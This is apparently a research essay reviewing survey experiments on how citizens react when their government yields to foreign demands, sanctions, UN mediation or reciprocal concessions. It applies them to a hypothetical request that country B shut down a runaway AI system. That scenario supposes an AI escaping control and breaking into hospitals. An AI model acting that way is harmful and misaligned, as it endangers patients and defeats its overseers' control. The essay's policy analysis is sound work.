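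Liou attributes part of the backlash to a fear that the EU threatened India's economy, but the dissertation's own estimates suggest the opposite. On the equality question, the effect through economic fear raised support by 0.08 points, while all other effects combined lowered it by 0.43. The experiment also combined a foreign source, a threat and the government's reply in a single text, so it can't show which caused the backlash. A polite request from the EU might not have reduced support.

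Timothy Frye, a political scientist, found a much weaker reaction in Russia. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag* describes his nationally representative survey of 2,000 Russians in November 2016, which gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the questions. Information about sanctions had little effect on support for the Russian leadership. Frye's journal article *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, which covers two surveys, reports that this information even led some groups to withdraw support from the government.

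Russians reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, average support was 3.59 among people reminded only of the American sanctions and 3.71 among those also reminded of the reason. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and Frye attributes it to the annexation's popularity. If B's citizens resemble Russians, their opinion of the AI system may matter more than their opinion of A's pressure.

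The sanctions did hurt the reputation of the United States. In an earlier survey, a reminder of American sanctions cut support for the United States by 20 percentage points, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy, though the size of this drop is hard to interpret because people answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Frye did not ask about a Russian concession in his surveys, so the results don't show whether Russians would punish their own leader for giving in to the United States.

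In *Are sanctions pushing Russians to rally around the flag*, Frye finds little evidence that the sanctions moved Russians towards their government or against it. The reaction may have been weak because the sanctions were more than two years old by November 2016, so a reminder gave people little new information. The sanctions also targeted particular firms and individuals, which Frye thinks may have made them harder for the government to exploit.

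### Foreign courts and foreign-backed law

Mikael Rask Madsen, Juan Mayoral, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten came closer to the four-group design in a 2022 study of European courts. They gave people in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom short accounts of legal disputes, including one over a foreigner's extradition and another over a fine for burning Qurans. They varied who won and, separately, whether a European court disagreed with the national court.

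The judgment's outcome clearly affected whether people wanted to implement it, but it made little difference whether a European court had contradicted the national one. A European court's involvement had little effect even on nationalists if they agreed with the result. This suggests that complaints about sovereignty are often complaints about the decision. However, all five countries had accepted the authority of European courts by treaty, and none of the courts belongs to a rival, so the study is a better guide to a request under an agreed rule than to a demand from A.

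Bae also varied content and source separately, with 1,227 people in Australia and 1,134 in the Philippines. In the story, members of a persecuted opposition party have fled to the respondent's country, and their government formally asks for them back. Some respondents read that international law requires respect for national sovereignty, so refusing the request might violate the other country's sovereignty. Others read that the law protects human rights, so returning the refugees might violate those rights. The text attributed support for the law to democracies, non-democracies, a mixture of both, or nobody in particular.

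The sovereignty argument reduced support for letting the refugees stay, whoever endorsed it. On a five-point scale, average support fell from 3.74 to about 3.41 in Australia and from 3.21 to about 2.79 in the Philippines. In Australia, support fell most when only non-democracies endorsed the law.

The source mattered more for the human rights argument. In the Philippines, that argument raised support for the refugees when the story mentioned no states or said that democracies and non-democracies both endorsed it, but had no clear effect when only one group did. In Australia, it raised support only when the story mentioned no states. Bae suggests that people suspect a political motive when particular states invoke human rights. The comparisons between endorsers are fairly weak, however, because only about a hundred people in each country saw each version of the story.

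The appeal to sovereignty made people *more* willing to agree to a foreign government's request, because the argument concerned the other country's sovereignty. A could similarly argue that B's runaway system is violating A's sovereignty by breaking into A's hospitals. But most citizens lose nothing they own when their government hands over foreign refugees, so they may have found that easier to accept than they would the loss of a national AI system.

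### Why the studies disagree

The clearest difference is between a named rival and a neutral or unnamed source. Gorbachev, the Palestinians and the United States were all familiar opponents to their audiences, while Bae's endorsers were unnamed. The best single comparison is between the United States and the African Union in China, because only the speaker changed. Russia fits this pattern less well, because Russians knew who had imposed the sanctions and still hardly changed their view of their leaders.

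The public's reaction also depends on the subject of the criticism. In *Hostile Forces*, a book on Chinese responses to human rights pressure, Gruffydd-Jones (2022) argues that a defensive reaction is more likely when the pressure comes from a geopolitical opponent at a tense time, touches on the integrity of the nation, or repeats general attacks without new facts. By contrast, he lists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz's study of foreign criticism over the Paris climate agreement among the experiments in which criticism turned people against their own government's behaviour. Climate policy is more technical than territory or human rights, and the agreement had set out commitments in advance.

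Citizens also rarely hear a foreign message in its original words. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228 of 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure on China between 1979 and 2011. It was about twice as likely to report pressure from the United States as from other Western sources, and it almost never reported pressure from non-Western countries. In the 28 days after a geopolitical incident with the United States, it carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times. It hardly ever reported specific new allegations.

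A leader who wants to refuse a shutdown request can therefore publicise A's demand without its evidence. One who wants to comply can let B's engineers describe the fault before most people have heard that A was involved. This advantage may last only a few hours, since A's politicians and journalists will also talk about the request.

Finally, the experiments measured different outcomes. The clearest effects were on support for the EU's cause in India and on general support for the government in the Chinese COVID-19 study. Neither shows how many people would punish a leader for complying with a foreign request.

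### Predictions for a dangerous machine

If the objection is to the foreign source, B's citizens should accept a shutdown that their own engineers advise but resent the same shutdown when A demands it. They should resent it most when relations are tense and A makes the demand publicly. Asking through a neutral state, or letting B announce the shutdown, would therefore help B's leader even if the same systems were shut down.

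If people object to the shutdown itself, their opinion should depend on what they would lose and how dangerous they think the system is. They would resist turning off a popular national AI model even if their own president proposed it, but would readily give up an obscure company's servers even at A's request. In that case, A would do better to offer replacement computing power for B's hospitals than to look for someone more acceptable to deliver the request.

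An actual request would probably provoke both objections. Advanced AI is a matter of national prestige and the servers are on B's territory, so a rival's demand resembles the cases that produced a backlash. Unlike criticism of a country's human rights record, though, the request may concern a danger to B's own citizens, and A can offer specific new evidence that B's experts can test within hours. I expect a source effect when the request comes from a rival, but a smaller one if B's experts publicly confirm the danger.

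The effects of American criticism in China, mostly between 3 and 8 points, are a poor guide to the domestic political cost of complying with a foreign request, because reading a short article about a foreign complaint is much milder than seeing one's government obey a foreign demand.

Governments could learn more before a crisis by running the four-group experiment about a hypothetical shutdown. With 1,000 people in each group and approval rates like those in the invented example, the margin of error for the source effect would be about 6 points. The experiment could easily detect a 20-point effect, but could not reliably detect a 5-point effect.

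## Survey experiments: does a request from an international body cost less?

If B's citizens mainly resent obeying A, B's leader should lose less support by complying with a request from the United Nations than with one from A. Experiments in China, Japan and the United States suggest that leaders who back down are more popular when they cite the UN than when they give no reason. It is much less clear whether citing the UN works better than giving another respectable reason.

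### Five ways for China to concede

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) ran a survey experiment in China in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They compared public support for a Chinese leader who simply made concessions with support for one who conceded in five other ways. The leader could pledge to use economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation, cite the harm conflict would do to China's development, accept UN mediation, or back down in the face of American military threats.

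The first four, including UN mediation, all raised approval above the baseline. Yielding to the American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks.

This is the closest evidence so far on how the public judges a leader who gives way. The baseline leader also made concessions, so a dislike of conceding can't by itself explain the extra disapproval after the American threats. People seem to have objected to the reason for the concession. However, the experiment combined American involvement with a threat of force, so it doesn't show how people would have reacted to a polite American request.

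UN mediation also differs from a UN demand. A mediator usually asks something of both sides, and the leader in the experiment chose to accept the help. A shutdown request addressed only to B would ask nothing of A. It would be more like mediation if UN officials helped A and B agree on what each would do, perhaps with A opening its own systems to inspection while B suspended the dangerous one.

The UN probably began with an advantage in China. The Japan Times (2014) reported a poll in which most Chinese respondents said maritime disputes with Japan should be settled at the UN rather than on the battlefield. China also has a veto in the Security Council, and its government praises the UN in official texts. An unfamiliar AI safety body, or one founded by A's allies, could not count on the same goodwill.

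Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, an American strategy of increasing the harm from a crisis could make it harder for them to back down. Their approval figures can't show whether public opinion constrains those leaders.

### A test for provocation

Quek later ran a related experiment on 1,531 Americans in January 2020, reported in *Untying Hands* (2022). He adapted Tomz's story about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. The American president says the US military will push out the invaders if the attack continues. It continues, the president sends no troops, and the invader wins.

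One group read only this, and each of the other five groups also read a sentence about something that happened before the president backed down. The table shows how many people approved of the president's handling of the situation. The last two columns give the results of Quek's statistical models as changes in odds. For example, people who read the UN statement had 73% higher odds of giving a more favourable answer about the president than people who read no extra sentence.

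| Extra sentence | Approval | Increase in odds of a better rating for the president | Increase in odds of a better answer about America's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | – | – |
| The invader threatens to make intervention very costly | 35% | 59% | 54% |
| The invader promises to cooperate on regional stability after the war | 36% | 63% | 63% |
| The invader says outsiders should not be involved | 41% | 101% | 33% |
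| The UN Secretary-General calls unilateral intervention inappropriate | 40% | 73% | 70% |
| Military experts warn that intervention would be very costly | 36% | 67% | 37% |

All five sentences made backing down more acceptable, by at least 12 points. With about 255 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 8 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain the differences among them.

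The UN statement therefore raised approval by 17 points compared with no reason, but by only 4 points compared with the experts' warning. Most of its benefit may come from giving people *some* reason for the president's change of mind. If B's own engineers have already explained publicly why the servers must be shut down, a supporting statement from the UN may add little.

The UN statement had the largest estimated effect on how people thought the episode had affected America's reputation. The invader's appeal to non-interference produced the highest approval, but its effect on reputation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. People may accept that the president was right to stay out and still think the country looks worse for having threatened to go in.

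Party loyalty affected these judgments more than any of the sentences did. Republicans had more than twice the odds of giving a more favorable answer about America's reputation, perhaps because the president at the time was a Republican. Likewise, whether people in B accept their leader's reason for a shutdown may depend almost entirely on whether they support the leader.

The invader's threat and the experts' warning both told people that intervention would be very costly, so comparing them tests for the provocation effect. If being threatened makes people want to fight back, they should approve less of a president who backs down after the threat than of one who backs down after the warning. Approval was 35% after the threat and 36% after the warning, so there was no sign of the effect.

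That doesn't rule out a modest effect. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the true difference could be anything from 9 points lower approval after the threat to 7 points higher. The two sentences also differed slightly, because the invader threatened to impose costs, whereas the experts described costs that might arise in any war. Perhaps most importantly, the invader was unnamed, so respondents had no history of rivalry with it to be angry about.

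### Why a threat helped in one study and hurt in the other

A foreign threat made backing down more popular in the American experiment and less popular in the Chinese one. The most obvious explanation is that the Chinese respondents read about the United States, a familiar rival, while the Americans read about an unnamed country. That would fit the difference between American and African Union criticism of China.

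The demands also differed. In the American story, the invader wanted the United States to stay out of a war between other countries, while in the Chinese story, the United States was pressing China to back down in its own dispute with Japan. Giving in may feel more humiliating when the dispute concerns one's own country, and when the threat comes from an outsider that has joined the other side.

An experiment in Japan complicates both explanations. For *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao (2025) surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021. In the scenario, China occupies part of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. The Japanese government first takes a tough stance and then backs down. Only 21% approved when the government gave no reason for backing down, and approval was 15 points higher when it cited a Chinese threat of war.

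Here the threat came from a named rival and concerned territory that the respondents' own country had just lost, yet the threat still helped the government. So neither the rival's name nor the territory can fully explain what happened in China. Japan's strong anti-war tradition may make avoiding war a more acceptable reason to give in there. People may also find it less humiliating to yield to the opponent in a dispute than to a third country that interferes. The wording may matter too, since saying that a government is preventing a war sounds different from saying that it simply gave in.

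Threats can also have opposite effects on citizens' policy preferences and their opinions of a leader. In *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, a study of how the war in Ukraine affected Chinese opinion on Taiwan, Western military action reduced support for invading Taiwan but had a negligible effect on support for milder military coercion. Citizens may therefore become less willing to fight when they see what a war could involve, but still despise a leader who obeys an American ultimatum.

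A can warn B's citizens that the AI system will damage their hospitals if it stays on, and B's own experts can confirm this. If A instead threatens to damage those hospitals itself unless B complies, it gives B's leader a reason to comply but also gives nationalists a reason to object. The Japanese result suggests that the reason to comply sometimes outweighs the nationalist objection, but the Chinese result suggests that A shouldn't rely on this.

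Economic threats may not provide a useful excuse. When the Japanese government cited the risk of Chinese sanctions, approval was only 1 point higher than when it gave no reason. Nguyen Cao suggests that people may have been confident Japan could withstand sanctions because it had survived earlier Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports. People may also have thought that lost territory was worth more than lost trade. B's citizens could likewise value a national AI system more than lost trade, in which case sanctions would make refusing more expensive without making compliance easier to defend.

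### The UN compared with a court

The Japanese experiment also tested two ways of involving an international institution. When the government backed down and called for UN mediation, approval was 35%, 14 points higher than when it gave no reason. Announcing that it would take China to an international court raised approval by 21 points, to about 42%, and citing heavy casualties raised it by 17 points. As in the American experiment, involving the UN clearly raised approval, but not clearly more than other good reasons did.

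An earlier Japanese experiment by Kohama, Quek and Tago found a similar gain in approval from involving the UN. Nguyen Cao puts approval in that experiment at about 45% when no reason was given and about 60% with UN mediation. In its scenario, China flew drones over disputed territory but did not capture any. The government was much less popular throughout in the scenario where it had lost an island. An international body may make a painful concession less unpopular and still leave most people opposed to it.

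The court's lead over the UN was about 7 points, which could be due to chance. If the lead is real, it is probably because suing China is a way of fighting back. Nguyen Cao suggests that people expected Japan to win and liked publicly naming China as the wrongdoer. If so, respondents rewarded the government for continuing the dispute in court rather than for deferring to judges.

B's leader could use the same combination by suspending the AI system for a week, submitting A's evidence to an international panel, and demanding compensation if the panel found the alarm was false. B's public would see less obedience in this than in a shutdown alone. A would still get the system's power cut off within hours, and should have little to fear from a review if its evidence was good.

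The court could also rule against B. A leader who has used an international panel to justify a temporary shutdown will find it harder to reject the panel's decision to make the shutdown permanent. That risk may be acceptable to a leader who believes A's warning, but it would deter one who only wants to gain time.

### What Security Council approval adds

A larger body of research examines whether Security Council approval increases public support for military action. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter reported in 2004 that American presidents gained up to nine points more approval from using force when the Council supported the action. This suggests that the Council's support can affect public opinion even in a powerful country that often acts without it.

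Citizens may care about the Council's approval for several reasons. They may take it as a second opinion on whether their leader is right, or as a sign that other countries will share the burden. Some people value international law for its own sake. Others may see a Council resolution as a promise that their country ought to keep. Each reason would call for a different multilateral request. If people want help with the burden, for example, the resolution should promise replacement computing power for B's hospitals. If they see the resolution as a promise by their country, it would help if B had voted for it.

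The second-opinion explanation implies that an endorsement's effect depends on who gives it. Joseph Grieco and colleagues argued in 2011 that endorsements by international institutions matter most to people who distrust their president's judgment but value the institution. In B, such people could be moderate critics of the leader who suspect a secret deal with A. Nationalists who distrust both the leader and the UN would be harder to persuade.

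The value of the second opinion also depends on whether the members could have said no. In the earlier invented example, A's demand raised citizens' estimate of the chance that the system was dangerous from 50% to only 60%. If A's allies would repeat whatever A said, their support shouldn't change that estimate. Suppose citizens instead hear first from a country friendly to B that has examined the evidence. They believe this country would have a 70% chance of supporting a shutdown if the system were dangerous and a 10% chance if it were harmless. Its support should raise their estimate from 50% to about 88%, so one vote from a friendly country can raise the estimate more than thirty votes from A's allies.

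Most of this research concerns leaders who want to use force and seek permission. In this case, the Council would instead be asking B's leader to do something unpopular. Its endorsement should still help show that the danger is real, but it can't show that the leader acted freely.

Evidence from real disputes suggests that the effect also depends on the type of government. In territorial disputes between 1946 and 1995, opposition from an international organisation made a country less likely to escalate a conflict only when its government was more accountable to its people. A plausible reason is that citizens who respect the organisation need some means of punishing a leader who ignores it. In a dictatorship, the UN may help a leader who already wants to comply but put little pressure on one who doesn't.

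### When the international body turns to one's own country

People may like international institutions in general but dislike them when they investigate close to home. Chapman and Chaudoin (2017), in *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions*, tested this with 1,000 respondents in Kyrgyzstan in autumn 2015. They asked one randomly chosen group about an investigation in an unspecified foreign country by the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes people for atrocities. They asked the other group about a possible investigation into the violence between ethnic Kyrgyz and Uzbeks that killed hundreds of people in southern Kyrgyzstan in 2010.

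Support was 83% for the foreign investigation and about three-quarters for the one at home. Most people therefore supported an investigation in their own country even though Kyrgyzstan had not ratified the court's treaty. This is encouraging for a multilateral shutdown request. But when most people have only just heard of an idea, a survey measures their first reaction, before any politician has campaigned against it.

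Kenya shows how quickly such support can disappear. According to Chapman and Chaudoin, nearly 80% of Kenyans were happy with the court's investigation of the country's election violence in November 2010. A few months later the court charged several prominent politicians, and its approval fell sharply, especially in their home regions. Two of the accused formed an alliance and won the next national election, largely by campaigning against the court. They then used their offices to obstruct their cases.

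The Kenyan public turned against the court when it named particular leaders. A shutdown request could provoke less anger if it named the AI system and didn't accuse anyone in B of a crime. But if the system belonged to a famous national company, its owners could have the same effect on public opinion as the accused politicians did.

Nationalism explains only part of the reaction in Kyrgyzstan. Support fell most in the regions that had seen the violence, and members of the most victimised group were among those who reacted most strongly. Chapman and Chaudoin think that many feared an investigation would disturb a fragile peace. These people may have objected to the investigation's effects rather than to foreigners running it. The experiment can't separate the two objections, because no respondent read about a Kyrgyz court investigating the same violence.

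If the same is true of a shutdown, resistance may be strongest among people who depend on the servers, including some whom the AI system has already harmed. A hospital that has lost patient records to it may still urge the government not to cut its power. An international body could do more for such people by organising backup services than by explaining its legal authority. Knowing about the court did not soften the reaction in Kyrgyzstan either, so publicising a new AI body in advance might not help much.

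Supporters of the Kyrgyz government reacted especially badly to an investigation at home. Human rights groups had accused the government of complicity in the violence, so its supporters had a reason to protect it. A request that accused B's government of negligence could likewise provoke the government's supporters, whom the leader most needs. But if the leader publicly welcomed the request, their loyalty might lead them to accept it.

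### Citizens can still see who is behind the request

Going through an international body doesn't hide which country brought the case. Chung (2025), in *Strategic Censorship?*, told 1,656 Chinese adults about disputes at the World Trade Organization. Those who read that the United States had brought a case against China had significantly more negative attitudes towards international institutions and free trade than those who read that China had brought one against the United States. The gap was smaller and less significant when the European Union took the place of the United States.

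Chung found that any mention of a legal case reduced support for international law, even when China had brought the complaint. People may have concluded that the organisation was a place where countries fight rather than cooperate. Chung measured attitudes to the institutions, not to the Chinese government.

The press can strengthen the impression that a rival is using the institution. Chung also examined how 116 Chinese newspapers covered trade disputes involving China. They gave disputes with the United States a good deal of coverage whichever side had brought the case, but in disputes with other parties they were far less likely to report cases against China than cases China had brought. The difference was larger in official party papers than in commercial ones, which suggests that the government influenced the coverage.

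A therefore gains little by sending its complaint to an international body if newspapers in B report that A has forced the country to answer to foreigners. It might be better for the body's own technical staff to detect the problem, or for a neutral country with similar evidence to raise it. Each case A brings against B may make B's public trust the body less, so a body that handles only A's complaints could soon stop providing political cover for B's leader.

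### Refraining abroad and acting at home

In Quek's experiment, the UN Secretary-General asked the United States to refrain from acting abroad, so a president who complied kept American soldiers at home and saved taxpayers money. To comply with a UN shutdown request, B's officials would have to enter a data centre on their own soil, cut the power and tell customers why their services have stopped. Citizens may tolerate an international body telling their government what not to do elsewhere and still reject its instructions about property at home.

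In Quek's experiment, the invader's claim that outsiders should stay out helped to excuse a president who stayed out, and it produced higher approval than any other sentence. In a shutdown dispute, B's nationalists would instead use the principle of non-interference to argue for refusing the request. They could apply it to the UN as well as to A, much as Iran's leaders presented Security Council demands to stop enriching uranium as a denial of the country's rights.

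Some evidence does concern domestic policy. Chapman and Chaudoin describe an experiment by Anjum, Chilton and Usman in a university area of Pakistan, in which UN endorsement increased support for women's rights reforms among people who already had confidence in the UN. A reform that gives people new rights is easier to support than an AI shutdown, but the result suggests that UN endorsement can increase domestic support for a policy where people already trust the organisation.

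The wording of the request may narrow the gap. An international body could ask B to stop the runaway system from entering computers in other countries, and let B's engineers decide how. If cutting the power was the only reliable way, B's leader could describe the shutdown as preventing harm abroad, which is closer to what the UN asked of the president in Quek's story. But the servers would still be off, and B's customers might not care how the leader described the shutdown.

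## Survey experiments: do joint and reciprocal steps cost less?

A UN request to switch off B's servers requires nothing of A. A joint request requires A to take part in the announcement, which makes it harder to say that one side won. A reciprocal request requires A to take a similar step in return for B's. One can happen without the other: A and B could jointly announce that only B's servers will go off, or A could shut down a data centre of its own without consulting B.

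Experiments on trade and territorial disputes suggest that both joint and reciprocal steps can make a concession more popular. The evidence on reciprocal steps is more detailed, but it comes mostly from tariffs and investment. None of the experiments included a foreign demand to shut something down.

### Can both leaders claim to have won?

Two leaders can be stuck in a conflict because each would lose support by backing down. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek, 2024) proposes a way out. The side that backs down lets the other claim victory, but persuades its own citizens that it has won too. To do so, it needs a "win frame", a description that presents its action as a success.

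An experiment during the trade war between the United States and China tested "win frames", which describe an outcome as a victory. Some frames led people to see the outcome as a win for China and reduced the support that the Chinese government lost by de-escalating. But the American government could undermine the Chinese government's efforts by using the same frames, even if the United States was the one backing down. People seem to judge who won partly by how the rival describes the result.

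B's leader could say that B's own engineers had caught a dangerous fault before it reached the country's hospitals. If A's president then told reporters that pressure had worked, many people in B would stop believing that account. A joint announcement may be useful mainly because the two governments agree in advance on what A will say, as when the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But A's opposition politicians and newspapers aren't bound by an agreed text, and A's president has supporters who want to hear that A won.

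*Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago, 2024) reports experiments in Japan based on the country's real dispute with China. The ways of backing down that lost a leader less support at home also did less harm to the leader's reputation among citizens there, but they generally made no difference to the leader's reputation abroad. An excuse such as UN mediation may therefore satisfy a leader's own citizens and still leave foreigners thinking that the leader gives way under pressure.

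Citizens of B might then expect further demands. A could reassure them by stating publicly that it would have shut down one of its own systems on the same evidence. They would believe this more readily if A had done so before.

### Who proposes the deal, and how much each side gives

In *The Power of Compromise* (2020), Brutger concludes that leaders who propose a compromise themselves can reduce, or even avoid, the loss of approval and reputation from compromising. His survey experiments covered security and economic disputes. One varied the American president's party and strategy and, when the president compromised, whether the president or the foreign leader had proposed it. Liberals were more willing to accept a compromise, which gives Republican presidents more room to negotiate, presumably because they can win over some liberals by compromising and still keep most of their own party's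 support.

A could use this finding by sending its evidence privately and letting B's leader be the first to propose that both countries suspend certain systems and examine them together. A would then accept. The same plan would probably be less popular in B if A had proposed it, just as nuclear cuts were less popular with Americans who thought Gorbachev had proposed them. However, A's president would have to let B take credit for an idea that began with A's warning.

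The proposal also has to include a request to A. Kai He argues in *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war* that neither government wanted to move first because a unilateral gesture could look like capitulation. He suggests that China could publicly invite the United States to negotiate in China, or that a neutral country such as Malaysia could arrange a meeting. In both cases, a leader would start the process without conceding anything. If B's leader only offered to switch off B's own servers, critics could still call it surrender, whoever had thought of it.

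People also notice how much each side gives. In a 2021 experiment, Brutger and Brian Rathbun asked Americans about a trade agreement in which each country would cut its tariffs by 30%, 60% or 90%. Support was lowest when the United States had to cut more than its partner. It was about equally high whether the terms were equal or favoured the United States, although people thought equal terms were fairer. If B's citizens judge shutdowns as Americans judge tariffs, A wouldn't need to give up more than B to make a deal acceptable.

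### Do people return a rival's concessions?

People in many countries want their government to treat others as others treat it. Adam Chilton, Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley (2020) told American and Chinese respondents that a foreign country had made it easier or harder for outsiders to buy its companies, then asked whether their own country should ease or tighten its rules. In both countries, hearing about tighter rules abroad increased support for restrictions at home. A follow-up experiment in the United States suggested that people were more willing to reciprocate restrictions than openness.

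*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated a simpler version of the investment study in seven democracies, in which the other country had made purchases either easier or harder. People responded in kind in all seven. The average effect was 0.44 points on a five-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. It ranged from 0.08 in Japan, where it hardly mattered in practice, to 0.98 in Nigeria, and was 0.42 in the United States. A's officials therefore can't assume that a matching step would help B's leader as much as it would help their own president.

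Rivals might be an exception, because people who dislike a country may not want to return its favours. Parallel experiments in April and May 2023 tested this with 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese. Respondents imagined a trade war in 2025 that was costly to both countries. One government called for cooperation and removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other government then removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or kept all its tariffs. The table shows how many respondents approved of how their own country handled the situation.

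| What the two governments did | Americans who approved of the United States | Chinese who approved of China |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts first, China cuts more | 77% | 79% |
| United States cuts first, China cuts the same | 79% | 77% |
| United States cuts first, China cuts half as much | 63% | 84% |
| United States cuts first, China cuts nothing | 60% | 70% |
| China cuts first, United States cuts more | 67% | 76% |
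| China cuts first, United States cuts the same | 72% | 76% |
| China cuts first, United States cuts half as much | 69% | 67% |
| China cuts first, United States cuts nothing | 45% | 63% |

When their own country had made the first concession, people approved more if the rival matched it than if it did not respond, by 19 points in the United States and 13 points in China. This is probably the closest available estimate of how much a matching step by A could help B's leader. Most groups had between 200 and 250 people, so the margin of error for such a difference is 8 or 9 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain.

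Approval was only 3 points higher in the United States and 4 points higher in China when the rival made a half-sized response than when it made none, and chance could explain both differences. Approval was no higher when the rival gave back more than it had received than when it gave back the same amount. People may simply have asked whether the other side had done at least as much as their own. If B's citizens think the same way, a small symbolic shutdown by A would do little to raise approval, and A wouldn't need to offer a very large one.

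A could also move first, which would make it harder for B to refuse. When China had cut tariffs, 45% of Americans approved of their government doing nothing, compared with 72% who approved of their government matching the cut. The pressure was weaker in China, where 70% approved of doing nothing and 77% approved of matching an American cut, a gap that could be due to chance. Chinese approval was 14 points higher for a half-sized response than for none. A Chinese leader might therefore find it easiest to answer A's gesture with a partial or temporary shutdown, which might not be enough to contain the system.

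These figures probably make reciprocity look easier than it would be in an emergency. Removing tariffs also benefits a country's own consumers, while shutting down a data centre hurts the people who use it. More importantly, no leader in the story was obeying a demand, and even those whose concessions brought no response kept majority support. A leader who complied after an ultimatum would probably start with much lower approval, so a 13-point gain might still leave most people opposed.

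The experiment also suggests that returning the other side's concession appeals mainly to moderates, meaning people who did not rate their own country as clearly superior to others. Nationalists generally approved whether or not their country responded. Members of the Chinese Communist Party likewise gave strong support whatever China did. This might reassure a Chinese leader, but it may reflect loyalty that holds in a mild situation and would not survive an open humiliation.

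Another experiment with Americans, Australians and Germans found that people were less willing to reciprocate a tariff cut from an adversary, such as China or Russia, than one from an ally. So a matching step from A may well help B's leader, but less than the same step from a friendly country would.

### When the rival has behaved badly before

A matching shutdown would come after years of other dealings between A and B. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021, each with about 3,000 people. The researchers reminded some respondents that the United States had raised trade barriers, then asked everyone what China should do with its own trade policy. Answers were scored from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more open trade. The reminder lowered the average by about two-thirds of a point in April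 2019 and by 0.91 points in spring 2021. It also raised the share who wanted more protection from 13% to 26% in the first survey and from 52% to 70% in the last.

Events may have had a larger effect than the reminders. Among people who received no reminder, average support for open trade was about 2 points lower in July and August 2019 than in April. Between the two surveys, the United States had raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and restricted American business with the telecommunications company Huawei. The surveys used different people, so other causes are possible, but Steinberg and Tan could not explain the fall by differences in age, education or other measured characteristics.

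A wish to retaliate against the United States made up only a small part of the reaction. People also became less supportive of trade with the rest of the world. Steinberg and Tan see this as generalised reciprocity, in which someone who has been treated badly becomes less cooperative with everyone. If A has recently punished B with sanctions, B's citizens may therefore be less open to a shutdown request even from a neutral country.

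The first two surveys included a parallel experiment on advanced technology, which is closer to AI. Chinese respondents who read about American technology restrictions were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign technology firms. If A restricts chip exports to B, it may therefore make its own later shutdown request less popular there. A could offer to relax those restrictions in return for a shutdown, but B's nationalists might ask why it had not done so earlier, and A's own hawks would object to rewarding a country for losing control of an AI system.

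In the second experiment, one group read about the American tariffs and also read that raising tariffs in response would break World Trade Organization rules. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than that of people who read only about the American tariffs, but still lower than that of people who read nothing about them. This somewhat supports the idea that a rule agreed before a crisis would make a shutdown easier to accept.

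### Would people support an AI pause that also bound a rival?

No published survey experiment appears to have varied whether a rival country would also be bound by an AI treaty, pause or shutdown. This is a serious gap because citizens may view AI very differently from tariffs. They may see AI development as a race in which even a short pause helps the other side, or as a danger that both sides would be glad to stop.

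The nearest evidence comes from climate agreements. Michael Bechtel, Federica Genovese and Kenneth Scheve showed people in four wealthy democracies pairs of possible agreements that differed in how many countries took part and in those countries' share of global emissions. Broader participation made an agreement more popular. But broader participation also makes a climate agreement more effective, so people may have wanted a better result as well as equal treatment. By contrast, if the AI system runs only in B, also shutting down servers in A would make the measure fairer but would not improve anyone's safety.

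An experiment could isolate the effect of reciprocity by telling all respondents in B that the runaway system is in one local data centre, that A has asked for a shutdown, and that B's government has complied. One group reads nothing about A's own servers, another reads that A has shut down an equally large data centre, and a third reads that A has promised to accept a similar request from B in future. If the promise reduced the backlash against B's government nearly as much as the shutdown did, A could avoid the large loss of shutting down its own data centre.

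### What A could switch off

A might be running the same AI system as B, either because a company in A developed it or because companies in both countries downloaded the same published model. A's copies could then have the same fault, so suspending them would be a sensible precaution as well as a political gesture. B's leader could truthfully describe the shutdown as a recall that applied in both countries. This is the strongest case for a reciprocal request, because nobody has to defend a shutdown that serves no practical purpose.

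If only B has the system, A could still shut down a data centre of similar size or suspend training of one of its own advanced models. It could also let B's experts inspect comparable systems in A, which would be a smaller sacrifice but harder for the public to see. None of these steps would contain the runaway system, but a real sacrifice could make A's warning more believable. In the earlier example, a bare demand from A raised citizens' estimate of the chance that the danger was real from 50% to only 60%. Suppose A would be 60% likely to switch off one of its valuable data centres if the danger were real, but only 10% likely if it were not. Seeing A do so should raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

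In practice the effect may be weaker. The University of Hong Kong's research summary *Professor Kai Quek* describes experiments on costly signals, in which one side accepts a loss to show that it is serious. The people receiving the signals gave way less than the senders expected. A's officials might think that closing a billion-dollar data centre had proved their good faith when B's citizens had barely noticed it.

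Whether a matching shutdown is worthwhile for A depends on how much it changes B's decision. Suppose the runaway system will do 50 units of damage to A if it stays on, and a matching shutdown raises the chance that B complies from 40% to 60%. A then gains 0.20 × 50 = 10 units on average, so matching is worthwhile if it does A less than 10 units of harm. Switching off a commercial data centre for two days might do less harm than that, but switching off one that serves A's hospitals probably wouldn't.

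B's citizens could dismiss A's gesture as empty if A gave up very little. A might choose a data centre that was due for maintenance, move the work to another site, or restart the servers soon afterwards. The result for half-sized tariff cuts suggests that B's leader would get little more credit than if A had done nothing. The two countries may also disagree about what counts as equal. People tend to see their own country's actions as generous and the same actions by a rival as hostile, so B's citizens may think B gave more even when the two data centres are the same size.

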